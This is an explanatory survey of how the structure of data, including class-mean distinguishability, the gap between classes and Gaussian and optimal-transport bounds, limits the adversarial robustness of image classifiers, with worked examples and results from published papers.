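# How the structure of data affects adversarial vulnerability: class distinguishability, convexity and number of modes

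## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the role of data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it as some other animal after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. In the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the new label is "wombat".

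Researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in both the learning method, meaning the network's design and training, and the data. If examples of two classes lie close together, or if a class has an awkward shape, perhaps no method could do much better. Researchers have not settled how much of the vulnerability comes from the data. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments on image resolution but could not tell whether the effect they measured came from the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

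### Images as points in a space

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. These values are the coordinates of a point in a 784-dimensional space, called the input space. A classifier is a function that assigns a label from a fixed set to every point in this space, even though the vast majority of points look like television static.

Three collections of images recur in this research. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in this format. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and each photograph is a point in 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet is a far larger set of higher-resolution photographs, and its competition version has 1.2 million training images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are still in regular use. For example, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports attacks on both.

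Handwritten 3s occupy only a small part of the input space and are more concentrated in some regions than others. The class distribution describes which points occur as 3s and how often. Its support is the region where 3s can occur.

The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's answer switches from one label to another. An input's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the answer. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to adversarial examples like the panda when typical inputs lie close to its boundary.

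The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum w·x + b of the pixel values and answers according to its sign, so its boundary is flat and the distances to it have simple formulas. The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ2 length of w. The ℓ∞ distance has the same numerator, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If all 784 weights have the same magnitude, the ℓ∞ divisor is 28 times the ℓ2 divisor, and an image at an ℓ2 distance of 1 needs a change of only 0.036 per pixel. These small changes add up because the sign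 of each is matched to its pixel's weight, so they all move the sum in the same direction. Linear classifiers are therefore vulnerable as well as deep networks, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out.

### Measuring and training for robustness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately. One of their MNIST networks misclassified 1.54% of ordinary test images, but changes with a root mean square of 0.065 per pixel (an ℓ2 distance of about 1.8) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, since about half the digits still got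 the right label after random noise about fifteen times as strong had made them hardly readable.

Szegedy and colleagues also found evidence that adversarial vulnerability may come from the data. They fed the images made against this network to a smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them but made no errors on images with somewhat larger random noise. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the training set. This should not happen if the weak spots were accidents of one training run. But the networks shared a training method as well as a source of data, so these results don't show that the data is responsible.

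Most later work fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Researchers commonly use stronger attacks to tighten the bound. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), researchers widely regard AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, as the most reliable benchmark.

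Adversarial training is the main defence: the network learns from adversarially changed inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem,

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the attacker's change, E for the average over examples x with labels y, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. The inner part is the attack. Starting from a random point within the budget, it nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone too far, and repeats. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.

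Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an ordinary network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training.

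### Wrong compared with what?

Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature:

- **Changed prediction:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The answer differs from the classifier's earlier answer.
- **Wrong against the original label:** h(x′) ≠ c(x).
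- **Wrong against the new point's true label:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The three definitions are equivalent if the classifier labels x correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label, because then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this nearly holds for accurate classifiers and faint changes to photographs, but it stops holding as the perturbation budget grows. In an extreme case described by Mądry and colleagues, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can be expected to recover the original label.

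Diochnos and colleagues worked through a case in which a classifier looks very robust by the first definition but is fragile by the third. The inputs are random strings of bits. The true label is 1 if certain bits are all 1, and the classifier applies a rule of the same kind, perhaps with the wrong bits. Suppose the true rule involves 5 bits and the classifier's rule 100. On a random string, both almost certainly give 0. Under the first definition, the attacker has to change the classifier's answer, which means setting all 100 of its bits to 1 and takes about 50 flips on average. Under the third, the attacker only needs a misclassified input, and at most 5 flips produce one by making the *true* label 1 while the classifier still answers 0.

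The choice of definition matters most for theorems. A classifier that is right everywhere has no adversarial examples under the third definition, whatever the data look like, but it can still have many under the first, wherever inputs lie close to the true boundary between classes. So a proof that adversarial examples are unavoidable may apply to every classifier or only to imperfect ones, depending on the definition it uses.

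### Accuracy does not fix the boundary

Given the true distribution, the Bayes-optimal classifier assigns each point its more probable label, which makes it the most accurate classifier possible. It may still not be robust, because the distribution determines its labels only on the support and allows any label elsewhere.

According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if every point outside the support of the data distribution is meaningless, like static. The book uses a strict definition, under which an adversarial example must have the same true label as the original input. The classifier can have adversarial examples if some points outside the support are meaningful, as with images. A panda photograph with added noise lies outside the support because no camera took it, but a person still recognises the panda.

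For example, suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, from −1 to 1, with one class to the left of zero and the other to the right. A vertical boundary through zero classifies every example correctly, and the point at 1 is at distance 1 from it. If we tilt the boundary until it makes an angle of 5 degrees with the line of data, it still classifies every example correctly, but the point at 1 is now only 0.09 away from it. Both boundaries fit the data equally well, so we can't use test accuracy to distinguish them.

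When classes overlap or nearly touch, the most accurate classifier under attack can differ from the most accurate one on unperturbed inputs. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) examines the size of this difference as one of its main questions. For instance, misclassifying a few rare inputs can improve accuracy under attack if it moves the boundary away from many common ones.

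### Three questions

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable. Perhaps no robust classifier exists. Perhaps finding one takes too much data, or too much computation. Or perhaps nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet. The first reason concerns the data alone and the other three concern learning. Between them lies the choice of a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones or all networks of a certain size. For any dataset and budget there are thus three things to ask:

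1. Does any robust classifier exist for this distribution?
2. Does the chosen family of classifiers contain one?
3. Does training on a finite amount of data find it?

Bubeck and colleagues note that people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors. This is the best evidence that some classifier of everyday photographs can be robust to faint changes. In an artificial setting, one can check directly whether a robust classifier exists. Suppose two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and R, with R larger than 1. A rule that compares an input's distance from the centre with (1 + R)/2 keeps every example (R − 1)/2 away from the boundary. Yet in earlier experiments that Bubeck and colleagues discuss, networks trained on such data had adversarial examples for most points.

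Mądry and colleagues illustrate the question about families with a drawing. A straight line separates two groups of points, but it cuts through the squares that mark the ℓ∞ budget around them, and only a much more crooked boundary avoids all the squares. Their experiments also suggest that robustness needs a more complex boundary. Small networks that could learn MNIST well by ordinary training gave every image the same label under adversarial training. This shows that training failed within a small family, but it does not prove that the family has no robust member, and the two possibilities are hard to separate by experiment.

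Bubeck and colleagues proved that if robust classifiers exist for a range of possible distributions, a search through the candidates finds one that is nearly as good, using a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. However, the search may take exponential time. They also constructed a task that a simple linear rule solves accurately, and for which a modest amount of data determines a very robust classifier, but on which a broad class of algorithms needs exponentially many steps to find even a slightly robust one. These algorithms use the data only through averages, and they include the usual gradient-based training. The task is artificial, built from distributions that closely resemble a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, so the result shows that computation can be the obstacle to finding a robust classifier, but not whether it is the obstacle for photographs.

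### What researchers have measured about data

In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed the research on data and robustness. They kept 71 of 4,359 candidate papers from leading journals and conferences, then added six by following up references, for a total of 77. They grouped the findings by eight properties of data.

| Property | Meaning | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
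| Number of samples | Size of the training set | Robustness takes more examples than accuracy alone |
| Dimensionality | Number of values in each input | More dimensions go with more vulnerability |
| Distribution | The statistical form of the data | Some forms need far more training examples than others |
| Density | How closely examples of one class crowd together | Adversarial examples are common in sparse regions |
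| Separation | Distance between classes | Wider gaps go with more robustness |
| Concentration | How fast a region's share of the data grows as the region expands | Fast growth limits what any imperfect classifier can achieve |
| Label quality | Correctness and detail of the labels | Wrong labels hurt and finer labels help |
| Domain-specific | In practice, how rapidly brightness varies across an image | Attackers can use fine detail that people overlook |

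Xiong and colleagues found that the papers mostly agree on the direction of each effect. However, results on concentration bear on whether a robust classifier can exist, while results on the number of samples bear on whether training finds one. This difference matters in practice when, for example, training images that are too close to another class are deleted. Deleting them widens the gap between classes in the training set, which helps methods that label an input by its nearest neighbours. According to Xiong and colleagues, it does not work for more complex classifiers, because the underlying distribution is no better separated than before.

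They also criticize three aspects of the field's research. Most papers examine one property at a time, although the properties are related. For example, reducing the number of dimensions leaves fewer features to tell the classes apart, so it can also reduce the separation between them. If an experiment records only one of the two, researchers may attribute the result to the wrong cause. Many of the proofs assume simple synthetic data, such as uniform distributions or Gaussian mixtures, often with two classes of identical form. The experiments also use images almost exclusively. In malware detection, by contrast, many features are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot shift every feature a little, and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are poor measures of what an attack can do.

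Researchers have no agreed measure of separation. Some compute the total distance needed to move one class's examples onto the other's, while others look only at the closest tenth of each class, which makes outliers count for more. Both measures differ from r-separation, which requires any two examples of different classes to be at least 2r apart, and from distinguishability, which compares statistics of whole classes, such as their means. The eight properties do not include the convexity of a class. Small separate clusters within a class appear only in the suggestions for future work, as something researchers had studied for its effect on ordinary accuracy but not yet on robustness.

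## Class distinguishability

One way to measure how different two classes are is to compare their averages. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that if the averages are close together, no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust, whatever the training method. They proved a similar but looser result for quadratic classifiers. They also suggested that adversarial vulnerability in general comes from classifiers that are not flexible enough for their task.

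They measure robustness as the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under this measure, an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's prediction, regardless of the true label. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no decision boundary and so counts as perfectly robust, which means the measure is informative only alongside the error rate.

### A limit set by the class means

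If a linear classifier labels every example correctly and the two classes are equally common, the average distance from the examples to the decision boundary is at most half the distance between the class means. The signed distance from an example x to the boundary, (w·x + b)/‖w‖, is positive on one side and negative on the other. This formula is linear in x, so the average signed distance of a class equals the signed distance of its mean. All examples of a class lie on the same side, so their average distance to the boundary equals the distance from their mean to the boundary. The two means lie on opposite sides, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the distance between them. Because the classes are equally common, the average over all examples is half that sum.

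Errors loosen this limit. A misclassified example lies on the wrong side and lowers the signed average when it should raise it, so we have to add back twice its distance to the boundary. If no input is longer than M and the boundary passes through the origin, that distance is at most M. The bound becomes

ρ ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 2MR,

where ρ is the average distance to the boundary, m₁ and m₂ are the class means and R is the error rate. The last term doubles if the boundary misses the origin.

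For linear classifiers, class distinguishability is the distance between the class means. This distance can be small even when no example of one class is close to any example of the other. For example, photographs of cars differ in colour, position and viewpoint, so their average is a blur. The average of aeroplane photographs is also a blur, and the two averages may be nearly the same.

A linear classifier with a small ρ can still withstand a lot of random noise. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of the noise's length lies along w, the one direction that affects the answer. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's tolerance to random noise exceeds ρ by a factor that grows as √d. This fits the gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between the effects of random and adversarial changes to digits.

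### Images of a single line

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with images of √d by √d pixels. Each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, whose pixels are brighter than the background by 1. The classes also differ by a slight brightness bias a, which is added to every pixel of a vertical-line image and subtracted from every pixel of a horizontal-line image.

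A person would tell the classes apart by the orientation of the line. But averaged over all positions, vertical and horizontal lines give the same uniform grey, so the class means differ only by the bias. The difference is 2a in each of the d pixels, so the means are 2√d·a apart. A linear classifier that labels every image correctly can have a ρ of at most √d·a, and one that adds up all the pixels and compares the total with √d reaches this limit. With 25 pixels and a = 0.02, the limit is 0.1. If a = 0, the means coincide and no linear classifier can separate the classes.

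For images of four pixels, this quadratic function does much better:

f(x) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

x₁ is the top left pixel, x₂ the bottom left, x₃ the top right and x₄ the bottom right, so each bracket compares two diagonally opposite pixels. The bias cancels inside each bracket. The brackets have the same sign if the line is vertical, giving f = 1, and opposite signs if it is horizontal, giving f = −1. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make one bracket zero. The smallest change that does this moves the two pixels in a bracket, which differ by 1, ½ towards each other. Its size is √(¼ + ¼) = 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of a. The best linear classifier has a ρ of only 2a on these images, or 0.1 if a = 0.05.

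Both classifiers have zero error, but with this bias the quadratic one is seven times as robust. Its robustness can't improve much, since 0.71 is about half the distance between the nearest images of different classes.

### Quadratic classifiers

A quadratic classifier answers according to the sign of xᵀAx, a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixels. The relevant statistics are therefore the second moments. For each class, let C be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. For equally common classes and inputs no longer than 1, Fawzi and colleagues proved that

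ρ ≤ 2√(½K‖C₁ − C₂‖∗ + 2KR).

The norm ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. K limits how lopsided the classifier may be. A must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and the largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues may differ in magnitude by at most a factor of K.

The proof resembles the linear one, except that distance now scales with the square root of f. Suppose f(x) is positive and the most negative eigenvalue of A is −ν. If the attacker moves x away from zero along the matching eigenvector, a step of √(f(x)/ν) is enough to bring f to zero or below. Averaging these steps over the data gives the bound.

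For the four-pixel images, ‖C₁ − C₂‖∗ is 2 + 8a, while the distance between the means is 4a. Shrinking the bias therefore removes linear distinguishability but not quadratic distinguishability. The bound is loose, since it allows a ρ of about 2, nearly three times what the quadratic classifier achieves.

### Digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues then tested support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary as far as they can from the nearest training examples. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, lets an SVM draw a curved boundary. Higher-degree polynomial kernels and narrower Gaussian kernels allow more flexible boundaries. They trained the SVMs to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, with 2,000 slightly shifted training images, and aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 1,000. They scaled every image to length 1 and measured robustness on the training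 images.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness ρ | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial kernel, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial kernel, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

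For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the opposite class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the more flexible kernels were both more accurate and more robust, and the narrow Gaussian kernel was four times as robust as the linear SVM. On the photographs, the more flexible kernels were considerably more accurate but hardly more robust. Random noise did much less harm in both tasks. On the digits, the linear SVM tolerated random changes of length 0.97, twelve times its ρ.

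The theorems explain less of this than they might seem to. Half the distance between the class means was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, and the linear SVMs fall below these figures. But the linear SVM mislabelled 14.5% of the training photographs, so the error term adds at least 0.29 to the bound for photographs. This raises the bound to at least 0.35, which is nearly the whole distance to the opposite class.

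The quadratic bound is even weaker, at 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs without its error term. A classifier that labels every training image correctly cannot have a ρ above 0.72 for the digits or 0.39 for the photographs, because the attacker can always turn an image into its nearest neighbour from the other class. The quadratic bound therefore adds no further limit in either task. Fawzi and colleagues took the gap between the bound and the measured robustness as a sign that better training might help.

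They also tested convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They built networks with one, two and three hidden layers, and stopped training early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. Robustness rose clearly from one layer to two and barely from two to three. The number of filters in a one-layer network barely affected its robustness. On ImageNet, the much deeper networks VGG-16 and VGG-19 were about equally robust, and an average change of 0.3% of the image's length altered the answer in both.

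### Two Gaussian classes

The bounds so far use only averages, so they cannot give the exact error under attack. For that we need to know the whole distribution. Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian clouds with the same spread σ in every direction and means a distance D apart. The most accurate classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the means. An example is misclassified when noise carries it more than D/2 towards the other class. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε also succeeds on every example within ε of the boundary, so

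error = Φ(−D/2σ), robust error = Φ(−(D/2 − ε)/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, derived these formulas and confirmed them in simulations.

If the distance D between the class means is 6σ, the ordinary error is about 0.1%. An adversarial budget of σ raises it to 2.3%, a budget of 2σ to 16%, and a budget of 3σ to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In 784 dimensions, a typical example lies about 28σ from its own class mean, so a change of 3σ is only about a ninth as long as the noise already in the image. The distance between the means must grow as √d for a classifier to withstand changes that are a fixed fraction of this noise, while a distance of a few σ is enough for ordinary accuracy.

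No classifier can do better than the flat boundary on this data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved this in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* by considering an attacker who shifts every example by ε straight towards the other class. The shifted classes are again Gaussian clouds, now D − 2ε apart, and they overlap so much that every classifier must make at least the robust error given above, which is exactly the error the flat boundary makes. Distinguishability therefore sets the limit for all classifiers here, however flexible they are.

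It is debatable whether such an attack should count. In an example by Shi and Ding, the images have 361 pixels and the classes differ only in the mean brightness of the central pixel. The means are 8 apart and the budget is 5.7. By changing that pixel alone, an attacker can therefore move a typical member of one class well past the midpoint, which is 4 from each mean, and a person would agree that the class had changed.

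Shi and Ding therefore propose a separate limit on changes along the line between the means, 1.2 in this example. With this limit and σ = 1, a classifier that uses only the central pixel has an error of about 0.3% under attack. So a robust linear classifier exists for this more restricted attack, but training did not find it. A trained SVM still had adversarial examples within the limit because it also gave weight to pixels that carry no information about the class.

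### Dividing by the spread

In the formula for the ordinary error, the distance between the means appears only after division by σ. The general version of this ratio is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((m₁ − m₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of each class in every direction. A difference between the means counts for more in a direction where the examples vary little. This can reverse the ranking of two tasks, as the following calculation shows for spherical Gaussian classes.

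| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 2 | 0.5 |
| Spread σ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 5 |
| Error without attack | 16% | 0.6% |
| Error with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 | 21% | 31% |

Task A has the greater distance between class means, but task B is far easier without an attacker. Under attack, task A is easier. Dividing the distance between means by the spread of the classes ranks the tasks correctly for accuracy but not for robustness, because an attacker can perturb inputs just as far when the classes are compact.

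Two tasks with the same distance between means and the same spread can still differ in vulnerability if the attacker's changes are measured in a different norm from that distance. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, compare two tasks with a spread of 1 and means 12 apart. In one, the means differ in a single coordinate. In the other, they differ equally in all d coordinates, by 12/√d in each. Suppose the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 6/√d. In the second task, the attacker can move both means to the same point, so no classifier can beat guessing. In the first, if d is large, the attacker can only slightly reduce the difference between the means, and the best robust error is below one in ten million.

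For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the robust error depends only on the Mahalanobis distance between the means after the attacker has moved them as close together as the budget allows. Dan and colleagues call this distance the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. It depends on the attacker's budget and norm as well as the data, so no single number can rank tasks by robustness against every attack.

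When the attacker uses the ℓ∞ norm and the noise is the same in every pixel, any pixel whose class means differ by less than 2ε adds nothing to the remaining distance, and every other pixel loses 2ε of its difference. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the weak pixels still help accuracy when there is no attack, so the most accurate classifier uses them and the most robust one does not. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the exact condition for the two classifiers to coincide when the classes are equally common. The means must differ by the same amount, at least 2ε, in every pixel that the classifier uses, and by no more than that amount in the pixels it ignores. Real images are unlikely to meet this condition. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues showed in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*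 (2020) that the conflict between accuracy and robustness also grows when one class is more common than the other.

All these measures are zero if the class means coincide, but the classes may still be easy to tell apart. Suppose both classes follow bell curves centred on zero, one narrow and one wide. No linear classifier is useful here, but a quadratic one can assign everything within some distance b of zero to the narrow class. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) calculates the best b for each attack budget. The best classifier under attack can differ substantially from the Bayes-optimal one.

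### Is too little flexibility the cause?

Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task. The line images and the digits support this. A larger family of classifiers includes every member of the smaller families inside it, so its most robust accurate member is at least as robust as theirs. But the argument of Fawzi and colleagues has a gap, because training may not pick that member.

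Their own results for deep networks count against a simple version of the claim. VGG-16 can represent far more complicated boundaries than a linear SVM, but a change of 0.3% of an image's length was enough to alter its classification, compared with 4% for the linear SVM on aeroplanes and automobiles. The comparison is rough because VGG-16 was tested on ImageNet, which has many more classes and larger images.

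Bhagoji and colleagues compared the error of trained networks under attack with the lowest error any classifier could achieve. If two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, an attacker who can move each image by up to ε can move both to their midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. Matching up as many such pairs as possible gives the minimum error for any classifier. They computed this minimum for 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also trained networks adversarially on the same classes. The networks' error under attack was above the minimum, and the difference grew with ε.

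The CIFAR-10 classes were further apart than the MNIST classes, since it took a much larger ℓ2 budget to reduce every classifier to guessing. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST. In the SVM experiments, the photographs were closer together than the digits, at least partly because those images were all scaled to length 1. The distance between classes therefore does not by itself explain why classifiers of photographs are more vulnerable.

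Experiments with kernels better separate the effect of a classifier's flexibility from the effect of its training. In *A bayes-optimal view on adversarial examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) built realistic image datasets for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier. SVMs with Gaussian kernels consistently learned a robust classifier from this data, while convolutional networks learned vulnerable ones even where the optimal classifier was robust. The trend was the same with real images.

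*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) made a much broader comparison, of several kinds of kernel machine with fully connected networks and with LeNet, a small convolutional network. A kernel machine scores a new input by adding up its similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight. The tests mainly used three collections of small greyscale images (clothing, Japanese characters and digits). With ordinary training, the kernel machines' accuracy fell more slowly than the networks' as the attack budget grew. The advantage reached 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 points with two.

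Some of the results fit the flexibility claim. Narrower kernels were more robust, as in the 2015 experiments, and so were less smooth ones. Classifiers that approximate a Gaussian kernel with random features became more robust as the number of features grew. But WideResNet-28-10, a far larger network than LeNet, lost accuracy faster than LeNet under attack, though it was more accurate on clean images. Kernel machines that learn which directions in the input space matter, and adjust their similarity measure accordingly, also tended to become less robust as they learned, even though this learning can improve their accuracy.

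The training objective greatly affected robustness. On the Japanese characters, with an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy. The same type of machine trained with the squared loss kept 12.5%, and a Gaussian-kernel SVM kept 16.2%. All three build their decision boundaries from the same kind of function, although Yadav and colleagues tuned the kernel widths separately. The logistic machine was also more robust than adversarially trained networks, which kept at most 28.0%, though they had trained with a smaller budget of 16/255. However, it was less accurate on clean images than almost all the other models.

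These figures could overstate the robustness of kernel machines, because researchers developed the main attacks for neural networks. Yadav and colleagues repeated the tests with an attack that does not use the model's gradients. They found that the earlier tests had overstated the robustness of the random-feature versions of one kernel, the Laplacian, but not of the kernel machines themselves. The kernel machines' advantage was much smaller on photographs. In two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, they beat fully connected networks in four of the five pairs tested, by at most 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines against ℓ2 attacks and better against ℓ∞ attacks.

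## The gap between classes

The gap between classes is the smallest distance, in the attacker's norm, between two examples of different classes. Distinguishability is little guide to the size of this gap, but r-separation measures it directly. Classes are r-separated if the gap is at least 2r, so the largest possible r is half the gap.

The images of a single line show how the two measures differ. Without the brightness bias, the two classes have the same mean, but a vertical and a horizontal line share only the pixel where they cross. In images of 25 pixels, each line has four pixels that the other lacks, so any two images of different classes are √8 ≈ 2.8 apart in the ℓ2 norm and 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Conversely, two Gaussian classes are not r-separated for any r above zero, however far apart their means are, because Gaussian distributions extend without limit.

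### Half the gap is the limit

Suppose a classifier correctly labels two examples, x and x′, from different classes. Its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line from x to x′, so the decision boundary crosses that line at some point z. The boundary is therefore no farther from x than x′ is. Because the distances from x to z and from z to x′ add up to the distance between the two examples, at least one of them is within half that distance of the boundary. Applied to the closest pair of examples from different classes, this means that any classifier that labels every example correctly has at least one example within half the gap of its boundary.

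Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that some classifier always reaches this limit. It assigns each input to the class whose support is nearest. An example is at distance 0 from the support of its own class and at least 2r from all the others. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The classifier is thus perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r, though at exactly r there can be a tie.

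For two classes, the construction is the sign of

f(x) = (dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)) / 2r,

where X⁺ and X⁻ are the supports. On every example f is at least 1 or at most −1, and it changes by at most 1 when the input moves by r. Neural networks also compute a continuous score and round it to a label, so the theorem suggests a goal for training: the score should change slowly near the data.

The theorem proves only that a robust classifier exists. Constructing it requires knowing the full support of each class, which nobody knows for photographs. With a finite training set, the closest substitute is to give each input the label of its nearest training example, but this may need far more data to become robust. Yang and colleagues also constructed neural networks that were accurate and robust on some image datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

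### Gaps in image datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes).

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training images | Half the training gap, divided by ε |
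|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

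In all four datasets, half the gap exceeds the usual budget, so a classifier exists that correctly labels every image, apart from the few bad examples, under every permitted change. This holds even for the larger MNIST budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used, since half the MNIST gap is 0.37. On CIFAR-10, half the gap is 27 brightness levels out of 255, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified fewer than half the images correctly with a budget of only 8 levels.

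Yang and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the training methods. The methods they tested either let the score change too quickly near the data or did much worse on test images than on training images. They therefore reject the claim that a robust classifier must be less accurate.

### Counting the conflicts

The gap depends on a single pair of examples. If one photograph appears twice with different labels, the gap is zero, even though a classifier has to get only one of the two copies wrong. Counting how many errors an attacker can force on any classifier is more informative, and Bhagoji and colleagues computed a matching for pairs of image classes to do this.

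Suppose class A has examples at 0, 1 and 6 on a line, and class B has examples at 2, 7 and 12. With a budget of 1, the attacker can move two examples to the same point if they are at most 2 apart. Three pairs from opposite classes are this close: 0 and 2, 1 and 2, and 6 and 7. Under attack, every classifier gets at least one example in each pair wrong. The example at 2 is in two of the pairs, so one error there can account for both. At most two of the pairs have no example in common, such as 1 with 2 and 6 with 7, so every classifier makes at least two errors out of six.

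A classifier that labels points below 9.5 as A and points above it as B makes exactly two errors, on the examples at 2 and 7. With two classes, some classifier always attains the bound. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest number of conflicting pairs with no example in common equals the smallest number of examples whose removal ends all conflicts. If errors on those examples are allowed, a classifier can correctly label every point within the budget of the others.

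For distributions, the matching becomes a problem of optimal transport, which is about the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here it costs 1 to move a unit of mass more than 2ε and nothing to move it less. If D is the lowest possible cost and the classes are equally common, the minimum robust error of any classifier is

R = ½(1 − D).

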